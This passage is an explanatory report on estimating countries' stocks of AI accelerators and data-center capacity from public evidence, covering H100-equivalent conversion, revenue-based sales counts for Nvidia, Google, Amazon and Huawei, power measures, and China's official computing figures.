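# Estimating national stocks of AI accelerators and data-center capacity from public sources

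## What it means to measure a country's AI compute

A country's AI compute is the computing capacity it has available for building and running AI models. Nearly all of that capacity comes from AI accelerators, so in principle measuring it means counting them and adding up their speeds. No government publishes such a count for its own territory. Every national figure is an estimate that analysts piece together from evidence produced for other purposes, such as a chipmaker's accounts or a customs declaration.

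An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to run the enormous numbers of simple calculations in AI models side by side. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of compute as an instrument of national power, divides accelerators into graphics processing units (GPUs), application-specific chips (ASICs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Nvidia's GPUs made up over 60% of the world's AI compute in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Epoch AI is an independent research group whose databases appear in almost all work on this subject.

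Accelerators work inside servers, which are computers that also hold ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Tom's Hardware reports that a typical AI server holds eight accelerators at around $50,000 each, so the accelerators in one server cost about $400,000. Nvidia's larger rack-scale systems hold 72. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked to work as one machine, usually at one site. A data center is the building or campus that houses this equipment, including its power supply and cooling.

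The number of data centers in a country is a poor measure of its AI compute because most data centers have little to do with AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 391 AI-oriented facilities, including planned ones. These make up 4% of the facilities in its data but would hold 29% of the power capacity by 2030.

### From design to use

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design accelerators and have other companies manufacture them. The public information from the design stage is the chip's specification, which includes its peak speed, memory and rated power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page links to a catalogue of more than 180 accelerators. A specification doesn't show how many chips exist, but converting a number of chips into an amount of compute requires one at every later step.

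TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs to these chips. TSMC etches the logic circuits onto silicon wafers. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. A packaging process called CoWoS then mounts the logic and memory on a single base. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. This makes the chips easier to count, because most of the world's supply has to leave one island.

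Public evidence about chip fabrication and packaging is indirect. Industry analysts estimate how much wafer, packaging and memory capacity existed in a given quarter, and chip sales cannot exceed what that capacity supports by much or for long. Epoch calculates the components needed to produce the chips in its own sales figures and compares them with those estimates.

Taiwanese companies, chiefly Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most AI servers. When a finished server crosses a border, it enters customs records, usually in both the exporting and importing countries. Those records mostly contain a dollar value for a broad class of goods.

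Sales are easier to trace, because listed companies must report revenue. Nvidia reports revenue for its data-center business. According to Epoch AI's methodology, 80–85% of that revenue in recent years came from "compute" and the rest from networking gear. The compute figure also includes some software and cloud revenue, about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Assembly and onward delivery take time, and installation takes weeks or months more. A year-end count based on revenue therefore includes chips that are not yet running. It also excludes chips the vendor has made but not sold.

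Installation shows up in satellite images, building permits, power filings and company announcements, at least for large sites. For one operator, xAI, Epoch uses data-center operating capacity as a stand-in for chip purchases.

Public sources contain little information about how AI chips are used, though cloud contracts reveal some of it. The largest cloud companies split their chips among outside customers, their own AI laboratories, and products such as advertising and search, and Epoch says it cannot tell which of these takes the most.

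### Stock, flow and the national account

A stock is the number of accelerators that exist or are in use on a given date, and a flow is the number that companies sell, import or install during a period. A stock can grow while the flow falls. In Epoch's table of quarterly sales, Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and about 681,000 in the fourth, a fall of 14%. The stock, counted as all the chips sold since the H100 appeared, still grew by almost a quarter, from 2.9 million at the end of September to 3.6 million at the end of December.

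The total stock of AI capacity is easy to confuse with sales of new capacity. According to one Epoch page, world AI capacity is doubling every seven months, while according to a newer one, new capacity is doubling every nine. Both can be right because the first figure describes the stock since 2022, which grew about 3.3-fold a year, and the second describes quarterly sales since 2024, which grew about 2.5-fold a year.

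For a single country, one identity connects the stock to the flows:

**national stock = recorded imports + domestic production + unrecorded inflow − re-exports − retirements**

Each term on the right is a running total from a common starting date, early enough that the stock before it was negligible. For a country that exports chips it makes, analysts must also subtract those exports. Because a chip from 2022 is far slower than one from 2026, analysts usually express the terms in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 at a stated numerical precision.

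Suppose a country has imported 500,000 units on record and another 30,000 off record, made 50,000 itself, shipped 80,000 onward and scrapped 20,000. Its stock is 480,000. If the unrecorded imports were really 100,000, the stock is 550,000, and no one could detect the mistake from the other four figures.

Some of the terms are much harder to estimate than others. Recorded imports come from customs data. Domestic production matters most for China, where Huawei makes the Ascend line of accelerators but reports no revenue figure that could be used to work out the volume. Epoch's table lists exactly 100,000 Ascend 910B chips for each of the first three quarters of 2024, with a note that the error ranges should not be taken literally. The repeated figure probably reflects limited evidence more than steady production. Retirements are also hard to track because companies have little reason to announce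 that they have unplugged old chips.

A flow missing from one country's trade records can appear in another's. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Whether those servers count as recorded imports or unrecorded inflow therefore depends on which country's records the analyst starts from. An analyst who takes China's import figure and then adds a separate estimate for smuggling through Malaysia may count the same servers twice.

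### Power as a measure of size

Analysts also measure data centers by electrical power, which can be counted in more than one way. Facility power is everything the data center draws. IT power is the part available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.

A data center with 100,000 H100 chips, each rated at 700 watts, would have a total rated chip power of 70 megawatts (MW). Epoch's rule of thumb is that a whole AI site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the facility power would be about 140 MW. With an illustrative PUE of 1.25, IT power would be 140 ÷ 1.25 = 112 MW. Of that, 70 MW would go to the accelerators and 42 MW to other processors, memory and network equipment. The remaining 28 MW would go to cooling and electrical losses.

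An analyst who sees "140 MW" in an announcement and divides by 700 watts per chip will get 200,000 chips, twice the true number. An analyst who accounts for the rest of the server but mistakes facility power for IT power will get 125,000, still 25% too many.

### Chips on its soil, chips its companies own, chips its companies use

A country's AI compute can be defined by where the chips are located, who owns them or who uses them. Servers in Malaysia, for example, might belong to an American cloud company and run models for a customer in China. Their chips would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns in a footnote to its country shares that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or has access to it.

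A country's measured compute depends on whether it is counted by owner, location or user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, as well as compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow. Epoch AI's separate estimate of smuggling covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it also excludes the rented compute. Ownership is also a poor guide to who builds AI models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute and Epoch AI credits it to the cloud companies.

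None of the three meanings amounts to government control. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separately count the supply-chain activities that a country's firms carry out and those that happen on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland take part in nine such activities, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Companies headquartered in Vietnam take part in one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that neither link is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

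Even counting chips by location can be ambiguous. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval for large-scale imports to the mainland. Whether they belong in China's stock depends on whether the count includes Hong Kong, and they provided no compute while in storage.

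Below, a country's compute means the chips on its territory unless otherwise stated. Customs records, satellite images and grid data are all tied to places, so they best support estimates by location.

### Who wants the figures, and who produces them

Export-control officials have the most direct need for estimates of national compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) argues that compute suits this kind of policy because, unlike algorithms, it is physical and comes through a narrow supply chain. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries. The government has since rescinded the caps, but enforcing any such rule requires a running count of what each country has received.

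Grid planners want to know where electricity demand will appear. In *AI data centers are draining more power than the grid can provide*, Hale (2026) reports that AI sites are making it harder to predict how much electricity a region will need and when. Researchers who study the balance of power between states treat compute somewhat as earlier researchers treated steel output, as an indicator of national power. The same data are also relevant to how power is distributed within states. Epoch estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute.

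Despite the demand for a census of AI chips, none exists, partly because chips are hard to trace after export. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that most AI chips sold abroad are American designs, but they come from factories outside the United States and may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips and some overseas checks. These help it build individual cases but don't give it a register of chips. A fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the bureau had no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after export.

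Proposed remedies include the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require companies to verify the location of exported chips, and a central chip registry, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests. Both would cover only chips under US jurisdiction, so they would not show how many Ascend chips Huawei has installed.

So outsiders do the counting. Epoch AI publishes the most complete open data, which it began compiling because the public data "can be fragmented and incomplete", as *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts it. Commercial research firms probably know more but publish only part of their results. Epoch relies heavily on that part and warns that its own work is no substitute for the proprietary research. Think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security concentrate on smuggling. The International Energy Agency models the electricity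 demand of data centers in reports such as Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*.

These sources are less independent than the list suggests. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data to compare countries' AI clusters, and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of China's infrastructure is opaque. Stanford's survey gives the same growth rate and Nvidia share as Epoch. When two such reports agree, they may be repeating one estimate. The academic count of AI-oriented facilities is instead based on power capacity at identifiable sites, and it put 67% of the 2024 world total in the United States.

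Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

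## Converting different chips into one number

An Nvidia B300 has about 17 times the peak speed of an Nvidia H20, so a count of AI chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. The H100-equivalent (H100e) accounts for this by weighting each chip by its speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100 because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a number of familiar chips is easier to picture than operations per second.

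### The H100-equivalent

A chip's rating is the ratio of two speeds:

**H100e per chip = the chip's peak dense operations per second ÷ the H100's peak dense operations per second**

Both speeds should be at the same precision, the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Epoch compares chips at 8 bits because it believes the major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for both training models and running trained ones (inference).

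"Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, twice as high, which a chip can reach only when half the numbers are zeros that it can skip. An analyst who divides one chip's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed will mistakenly double that chip's rating.

For a mixed stock, the analyst multiplies the number of each chip by its rating and adds up the results:

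**stock in H100e = (number of chip A × rating of A) + (number of chip B × rating of B) + …**

Most of the ratings below are Epoch AI's. The H20's follows from Nvidia's specification of 296 trillion operations per second, and the Ascend 950's comes from Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 0.5 |
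| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.76 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| B200 and B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 |

The figure of 2.5 fits B200s and B300s inside Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Epoch AI notes that each chip in these systems has a 10% higher speed rating than a standalone one. The figure for a standalone B200 would be closer to 2.3.

Suppose country A has 300,000 Ascend 910Cs and 100,000 H20s, while country B has 100,000 B300s and 50,000 TPU v7s. Country A's stock is 300,000 × 0.76 + 100,000 × 0.15 = 243,000 H100e. Country B's is 100,000 × 2.5 + 50,000 × 2.3 = 365,000 H100e. Country B has 50% more compute, even though country A has more than two and a half times as many chips.

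### Why China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute

Real data show a similar pattern. According to 何, Epoch's October 2026 figures give China about 18% of the world's AI chips by count, compared with its roughly 10% of the compute. The 18% is less reliable than the 10% because it comes from 何's article, which wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington.

Dividing a region's share of compute by its share of chips gives the peak speed of its average chip relative to the world average. This is 10% ÷ 18% = 0.56 for China and 90% ÷ 82% = 1.10 for the rest of the world. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the peak speed of the average chip elsewhere.

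何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and sold it there from February 2024 until the US government banned it in April 2025. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report in which analysts put 2024 shipments at about a million chips, which would add only 150,000 H100e to China's compute. Huawei's chips are also slower than an H100. Over the same period, buyers elsewhere moved on to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, which raised the average speed of chips outside China.

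### Where peak speed misleads

An H100e figure measures chips' theoretical performance. Their actual output also depends on number formats, memory, networking and software, and these factors bias national comparisons in different directions.

The choice of precision often makes little difference, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, as it does for the H100. It matters for chips that lack one of the formats being compared. When a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. An older chip of this kind that peaks at 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second rates 0.51 against the H100's 16-bit speed, but only 0.25 against its 8-bit speed. The lower rating is fair for work that an H100 would do in 8 bits, but too low for work that needs 16. An 8-bit count can therefore understate the computing capacity of a country with many older chips.

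Converting chips by their 8-bit speed understates the computing capacity of countries with many Blackwell chips, above all the United States, for work that tolerates 4-bit numbers. A Blackwell B300 in a GB300 system peaks at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode.

Published ratios can mix precisions without making it obvious. Somala and Bye put the Ascend 950 at half an H100 and about a seventh of a B300. Together these ratios make a B300 worth 3.5 H100s, but at 8-bit precision it is worth only 2.5, so they can't both be 8-bit comparisons. The "seventh" probably reflects 4-bit speeds, since Huawei lists about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the Ascend 950. Somala and Bye estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with roughly 1/25 of the total compute. With the 8-bit ratio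 of one fifth, the same chip counts would give 1/20.

The H20 is harder to convert because it does arithmetic at only 15% of the H100's speed but has faster memory, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules. Memory speed matters when a language model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each word or fragment of a word. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and an H100 at most 48, so the H20 can be slightly faster for a single user. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, as it usually is in training. H100e therefore understates China's capacity to run models, by an amount that depends on how operators there group requests, but is a fairer guide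 to its capacity to train them.

Networking and software shift the comparison in the opposite direction. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which lose time whenever they wait for data from each other. The H800, another Nvidia chip for China, counts as 1 H100e because it matched the H100's arithmetic speed, even though its links to other chips were slower. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its planned SuperPoDs will link 8,192 chips, but Somala and Bye explain that distant chips will have less bandwidth between them than close ones. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed.

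Suppose a Huawei system reaches 30% of its peak speed in practice and an Nvidia system reaches 40%. Counting both at peak would overstate the Huawei system by a third relative to the Nvidia one. These percentages are illustrative, but if Huawei's systems do reach a smaller share of their peak speed, H100e overstates China's training capacity.

Some evidence suggests that the factors H100e leaves out have a large combined effect. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth in capacity for running AI agents with a 2.6-fold increase in 8-bit compute, so capacity per H100e grew about 1.8-fold. If much of the gain came from newer chips and the systems around them, H100e understates the lead of the countries that have them.

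### China's official exaflops

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes its own measure of national AI compute, called "intelligent computing" capacity. The ministry put it at 2,185 exaflops (EFLOPS) at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The ministry's five-year plan for the communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), gives 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025 and a target of 9,800 for 2030.

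Converting these totals requires knowing their precision. Xinhua labels the June figure FP16 (16-bit floating point), but the plan gives no precision for its figures. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) repeats the June total without the label, so a reader of the English version could easily assume 8-bit speeds. If the June total is 16-bit, it equals 2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 million H100e. If it were 8-bit, the divisor would be 1,979 × 10¹² and the result about 1.1 million.

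| Official figure | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,590 EFLOPS (2025) | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| 2,185 EFLOPS (June 2026) | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 9,800 EFLOPS (2030 target) | 9.9 million | 5.0 million |

The 16-bit column is the better reading for June because of how Xinhua labeled the figure. But if operators reported sparse speeds, the total would fall back to 1.1 million H100e, because the H100's sparse 16-bit speed equals its dense 8-bit speed.

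Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips were smuggled into China through 2025. It describes this as roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. The 16-bit reading of the official 2025 figure is much closer to that total than the 8-bit reading is. This only weakly supports the 16-bit reading, because the two totals may not cover the same machines.

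The plan's indicator table doesn't define which machines count as "intelligent computing", so the total might include old graphics processors and small inference cards that Epoch ignores, or leave out private clusters whose owners don't report them. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives a second official total, from China's National Development and Reform Commission, of more than 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July. That is at least 265 EFLOPS above the ministry's total from a month earlier, but the ministry's figures imply growth of about 100 EFLOPS a month in the first half of 2026. Either installation sped up sharply in July or the two agencies count different things.

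The 71.4% figure that accompanies the June total is the share of rack space that holds equipment, which is what the Chinese term in Xinhua's report, 上架率, means. People's Daily Online's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) calls it a utilization rate, but analysts also can't use it to work out how much of the capacity is in use, because a facility with full racks would score 100% even if its chips were idle.

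### Chips, megawatts and dollars

Analysts can also compare countries by number of chips, by electrical power or by money spent.

A chip count needs no assumptions about speed or precision. It is the right measure for checking sales against factory output, or for estimating how many chips a smuggler would have to move. But it is a poor measure of compute unless the chip models are known. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each. At exactly 10,000 each, the total would be 520,000 chips, equivalent to 78,000 H100e if they were all H20s and 395,000 if they were all Ascend 910Cs. Counts also don't reflect improvements in the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined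 compute of the TPUs shipped doubled.

Megawatts are the best measure for grid planning, and large sites are hard to hide from anyone who can see their power supply. But megawatts understate growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI tripled its data-center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Megawatts can also overstate the compute of a country with inefficient chips. A megawatt of rated chip power can run about 1,400 H100s, or 2,500 H20s that together equal only 375 H100 equivalents.

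Money is the measure closest to the raw evidence, since company accounts and customs records are mostly in currency, but the amount of compute a given sum buys varies widely. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, $1 billion would buy about 58,000 H100e as GB300s, at roughly $43,000 per chip, or about 13,000 H100e as H20s, at $11,400 each. Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU v7, so the same sum would get it roughly 190,000 H100e. Much of that difference is profit margin, because Nvidia keeps about 75% of a GPU's price and Broadcom perhaps 60% of a TPU's. Comparing countries by spending would therefore understate the compute of a country whose companies design their own chips and overstate that of a country whose companies had to buy H20s.

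## Counting chips from sales and production

An error in the estimate of the world's total AI compute distorts every country's share of it. If China has 2 million H100e and the world has 20 million, China's share is 10%. If the world total is actually 16 million, China's share is 12.5%.

Analysts estimate the world total from sales and production, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI accelerators and most of them publish accounts. Epoch AI estimates each designer's sales by chip model and quarter, then adds them up. Nvidia reports its data-center revenue every quarter, but Amazon has disclosed only one useful number, and Huawei publishes no usable sales figure.

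### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it sells, but its executives describe the mix of products on earnings calls. Epoch AI turns revenue into a count in four steps:

1. Take the quarter's data-center revenue and keep only the "compute" part, which leaves out most networking gear.
2. Deduct 1–5% for software and cloud services.
3. Divide the rest among chip models, using the earnings commentary.
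4. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

As a formula:

**chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price**

The quarter that ended in April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia gave unusually specific figures for it. H20 sales were $4.6 billion, about 13% of compute revenue, so compute revenue was about $35 billion. Deducting 3% for software and cloud leaves $34 billion. Nvidia said Blackwell chips, which at that date were mostly B200s, made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, and 70% of $34 billion is $23.8 billion. Subtracting Blackwell and H20 sales leaves $5.6 billion, which must have come from H100s and H200s.

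| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $23.8 billion | $37,000 | 643,000 | 1.61 million |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $25,600 | 219,000 | 0.22 million |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 0.06 million |
| Total | $34.0 billion | | 1.27 million | 1.89 million |

Almost a third of the chips were H20s, but they supplied only 3% of the compute.

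If the true price of a B200 were 10% higher, at $40,700, the same revenue would correspond to 585,000 B200s, 9% fewer, and the quarter's compute would fall by 8%. A 10% error in the H20's price would change the quarter's compute by only 0.3%. So it makes sense to put most of the effort into pricing the newest flagship chip.

Errors in dividing revenue among chip models partly cancel out. If a tenth of the revenue assigned to B200s came from H100s and H200s instead, there would be 64,000 fewer B200s and 93,000 more of the older chips. The total number of chips would rise by 2%, but total compute would fall by 4%. Compute would fall because one H100-equivalent cost about $14,800 when bought as a B200 and $25,600 when bought as an H100.

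Prices are the least certain input, since Nvidia publishes no price list. For the H100 and H200, the best evidence is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold 4 million of them outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. For the B200, most estimates are for a whole 72-chip rack. HSBC put the price at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip. Some of that money counts as networking revenue and some goes to the companies that assemble the racks, so Epoch uses a lower range of $33,000–42,000 per chip.

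Revenue from other server parts is harder to subtract. When Nvidia sells a complete server, its compute revenue includes ordinary processors and other components along with the accelerators. According to one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server cost about 38% more than its eight chips. But a 2023 estimate put servers that Nvidia assembled itself at only 20% of its data-center revenue, in which case the extra parts made up less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch allows for these parts by setting its price ranges somewhat higher and wider instead of subtracting them.

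### From ranges to a confidence interval

Each of these inputs is a range, and Epoch combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, such as $35,000 for the price of a B200, 68% for Blackwell's share and 97% for the hardware share, and calculates the number of chips. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The middle result is the median estimate, and the 5th to 95th percentiles form the 90% confidence interval. Epoch draws prices from a log-normal distribution, in which a price 20% above the middle value is about as likely as one 17% below it, since both differ from it by a factor of 1.2.

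Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a median of 521,000 B200s sold in the first calendar quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 444,000 to 609,000, or about 17% either way. The price range alone is about 13% either way. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the other inputs contribute about 11% (√(13² + 11²) ≈ 17). The sales estimate isn't directly comparable with the worked example, because Nvidia's quarters end a month later than calendar quarters and Epoch spreads each quarter's sales evenly over its months.

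A simulated interval reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst puts into it, so comparing an estimate with the company's own figures is a better test. Through October 2025, Epoch AI estimated sales of 4.3 million H100s and H200s, compared with 4 million in Huang's disclosure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with 3 million. The 3 million is half the number of Blackwell GPUs shown on Huang's slide, which was 6 million because Nvidia had counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately.

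The close match for H100s and H200s is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's disclosure helped set the estimate. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing it pushed the count above the disclosure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The Blackwell figure is a fairer test, and the model's count was 15% too low. If price alone caused the gap, the average Blackwell chip sold for about $33,000, not the $39,000 that Epoch's prices imply.

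Epoch uses the same method for AMD, a smaller rival, but the data are poorer because AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together. Epoch relies mainly on AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. It estimates that AI chips' share of AMD's data-center revenue fell from about half at the end of that year to about 30% by mid-2025.

### Google and Amazon: chips that are seldom sold

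Google designs TPUs mainly for its own data centers, so for most of their history it has had no TPU sales to report. But it buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch therefore applies its revenue method to Broadcom's accounts.

Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year was $12.2 billion. Its executives said that custom accelerators made up 65–70% of this, or $8–8.5 billion, and networking chips the rest. The main customers for the accelerators were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive sits on its board. That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Epoch's model converts this spending into an estimate of about 2.2 million TPUs for calendar 2024.

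There is no market price to divide by, so Epoch builds one from the cost of production. It adds up the costs of the logic silicon, memory, packaging and remaining parts, then applies an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin:

**price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60%, and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, and using 65% instead of 50% would cut the estimated number of chips by 30%. Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

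The mix of TPU models is uncertain too, since neither Google nor Broadcom discloses it. Epoch AI revised its estimates in January 2026 after experts said that Google switches production from one TPU generation to the next faster than Epoch had assumed. That change and a small adjustment to margins raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% but their estimated computing power by 36%. TPU estimates in H100e are therefore much less certain than estimates of the number of TPUs.

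The method is also getting harder to apply, because analysts can no longer estimate Google's share of Broadcom's AI chip revenue by subtracting a small amount for Meta. Broadcom reported AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for its third quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Google has also started to sell TPUs to outside customers, and SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* put Anthropic's demand alone at 1 million TPUs or more.

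Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to count from public sources. Amazon designs them through its own subsidiary and rents them out, at a cost to itself of perhaps $4,000 per chip, so there are no supplier's accounts from which to estimate their number, as there are with Broadcom's for TPUs. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from two large campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these would hold 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. The documentation puts this at about half of all Trainium2s and estimates a total of 2.5 million.

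In February 2026 Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium chips. Epoch AI adopted that figure, with a margin of error of perhaps 10% because "landed" could mean either delivered or running. Epoch also lowered its end-2025 estimate for the two campuses to about 1 million chips. Its original estimate was therefore too high for the number of chips at the campuses and too low for their share of the total, which was nearly three quarters instead of half. Satellite images can reveal the first error but not the second, because they don't show how many Trainiums are in ordinary Amazon data centers.

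Estimates of the number of older Amazon chips made in 2024 still range from 200,000 to 1 million. These chips are so slow that even 1 million of them would add only modestly to Amazon's total compute. Epoch left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

### Huawei: counting the ingredients

For Huawei, analysts estimate how many chips its supplies could have produced. Each Ascend needs logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and most models also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two. Whichever ingredient runs out first sets the limit:

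**maximum chips = the smaller of (usable dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip), less packaging losses**

Domestic dies come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that SMIC aimed to process 50,000 suitable wafers a month by the end of 2025 with a yield (the share of dies that work) of 20%. A standard wafer fits about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so SMIC would produce 50,000 × 80 × 0.20 = 800,000 working dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs at two dies each.

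That would be 4.8 million a year, about six times the highest estimates of Huawei's 2025 production. The calculation assumes that SMIC hits its target and makes nothing else on those wafers, although it also uses them for phone chips. Yield is also uncertain. Mizuho, a securities firm, put it at around 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). At that rate, the same wafers would produce 50% more chips.

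SMIC's yield may hardly matter for 2024 and 2025, because Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies could have covered its estimated production of 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch's estimates for the two years come to about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which need 1.9 million dies, or 2.4 million if a fifth of chips fail in packaging.

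Memory was the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI uses the same stockpile to estimate how many more 910Cs Huawei could build in 2026. It assumes that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, and that a fifth of chips fail in packaging. Production since late 2024 had used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 chips, of which 280,000 would work. This estimate is sensitive to Huawei's assumed share because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, only 1.5 million would remain, enough for 150,000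 working chips.

### Where the Huawei estimates part

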